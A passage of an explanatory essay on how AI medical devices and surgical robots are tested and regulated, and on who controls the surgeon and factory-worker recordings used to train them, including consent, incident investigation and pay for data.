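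Human surgeons are hard to inspect too. They leave out many steps when they explain an operation, and hospitals license them largely on supervised practice. In some respects a machine is easier to examine, because engineers can give the same policy thousands of difficult cases without hurting anyone. But examiners know a lot about how people's skills carry over from one case to the next, and they can ask a trainee why she stopped. They have much less experience with how a learned policy behaves outside its tests, and every copy of it may make the same mistake.

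Regulators are still working out what to require. Former FDA staff told Reuters that the agency's scientists used to try to "break" the AI in medical devices by testing it in varied clinical situations, but that about 15 of the 40 people in one specialist unit left or lost their jobs in early 2025. The US health department says its standards are as rigorous as before. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the agency counts both subjects among its priorities for new guidance in the 2027 fiscal year.

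### Who controls the recordings

Both training and testing depend on recordings of skilled people, who don't always have a say in how those recordings are used. The lung surgery study is typical. The robot's maker, Intuitive, supplied the device that recorded the surgeons' movements, and its proprietary software turned them into performance measures. The hospital also kept video of each operation. A university review board approved the study, and the researchers did not seek informed consent because they were analysing past operations.

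The privacy risk to patients from such a study is probably small, since an endoscope shows the inside of the body and the researchers keep the data in a closed archive. Trainees have more at stake, because the same logs could influence who gets to operate or who gets a job. Guo and colleagues also suggest that senior surgeons may be reluctant to hand over difficult steps while they are being recorded. If so, recording would reduce the practice trainees need.

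But without those logs, nobody would have known how little the trainees were doing. Guo and colleagues say that the hospital's training culture has since shifted in the trainees' favour, though their evidence is only anecdotal. The Norwegian colonoscopy trial shows that researchers can give people more choice and still collect enough data. The doctors gave informed consent, and patients received written information and could opt out of the national register. Opting out is easier to arrange for a register of results than for video, or for a model that has already trained on someone's operation.

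Control of the data also determines who can investigate an accident. A court order restricts access to the surgeon's records in one of the TruDi cases, and the FDA removes trade secrets from the incident reports it publishes. There are good reasons for both, but they make it harder for outsiders to find out whether the AI was at fault. An independent investigator with access to the device's logs could examine the cause without making patients' records public.

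Factory workers usually have less bargaining power than surgeons. The sewing machinist who wears a camera for an extra 10 yuan an hour is paid more for work she would have done anyway, and she may be glad of it. At her rate, the 10 million hours that the retailer JD plans to collect would cost about 100 million yuan (roughly $14 million), or less than 170 yuan for each of its 600,000 contributors. A company can keep using a recording for years after paying for it once. Contracts could limit how long the company may use it, or require the company to pay workers again when it sells the data. Without such terms, workers bear most of the risk that a robot will replace them and get little of the profit if it does.
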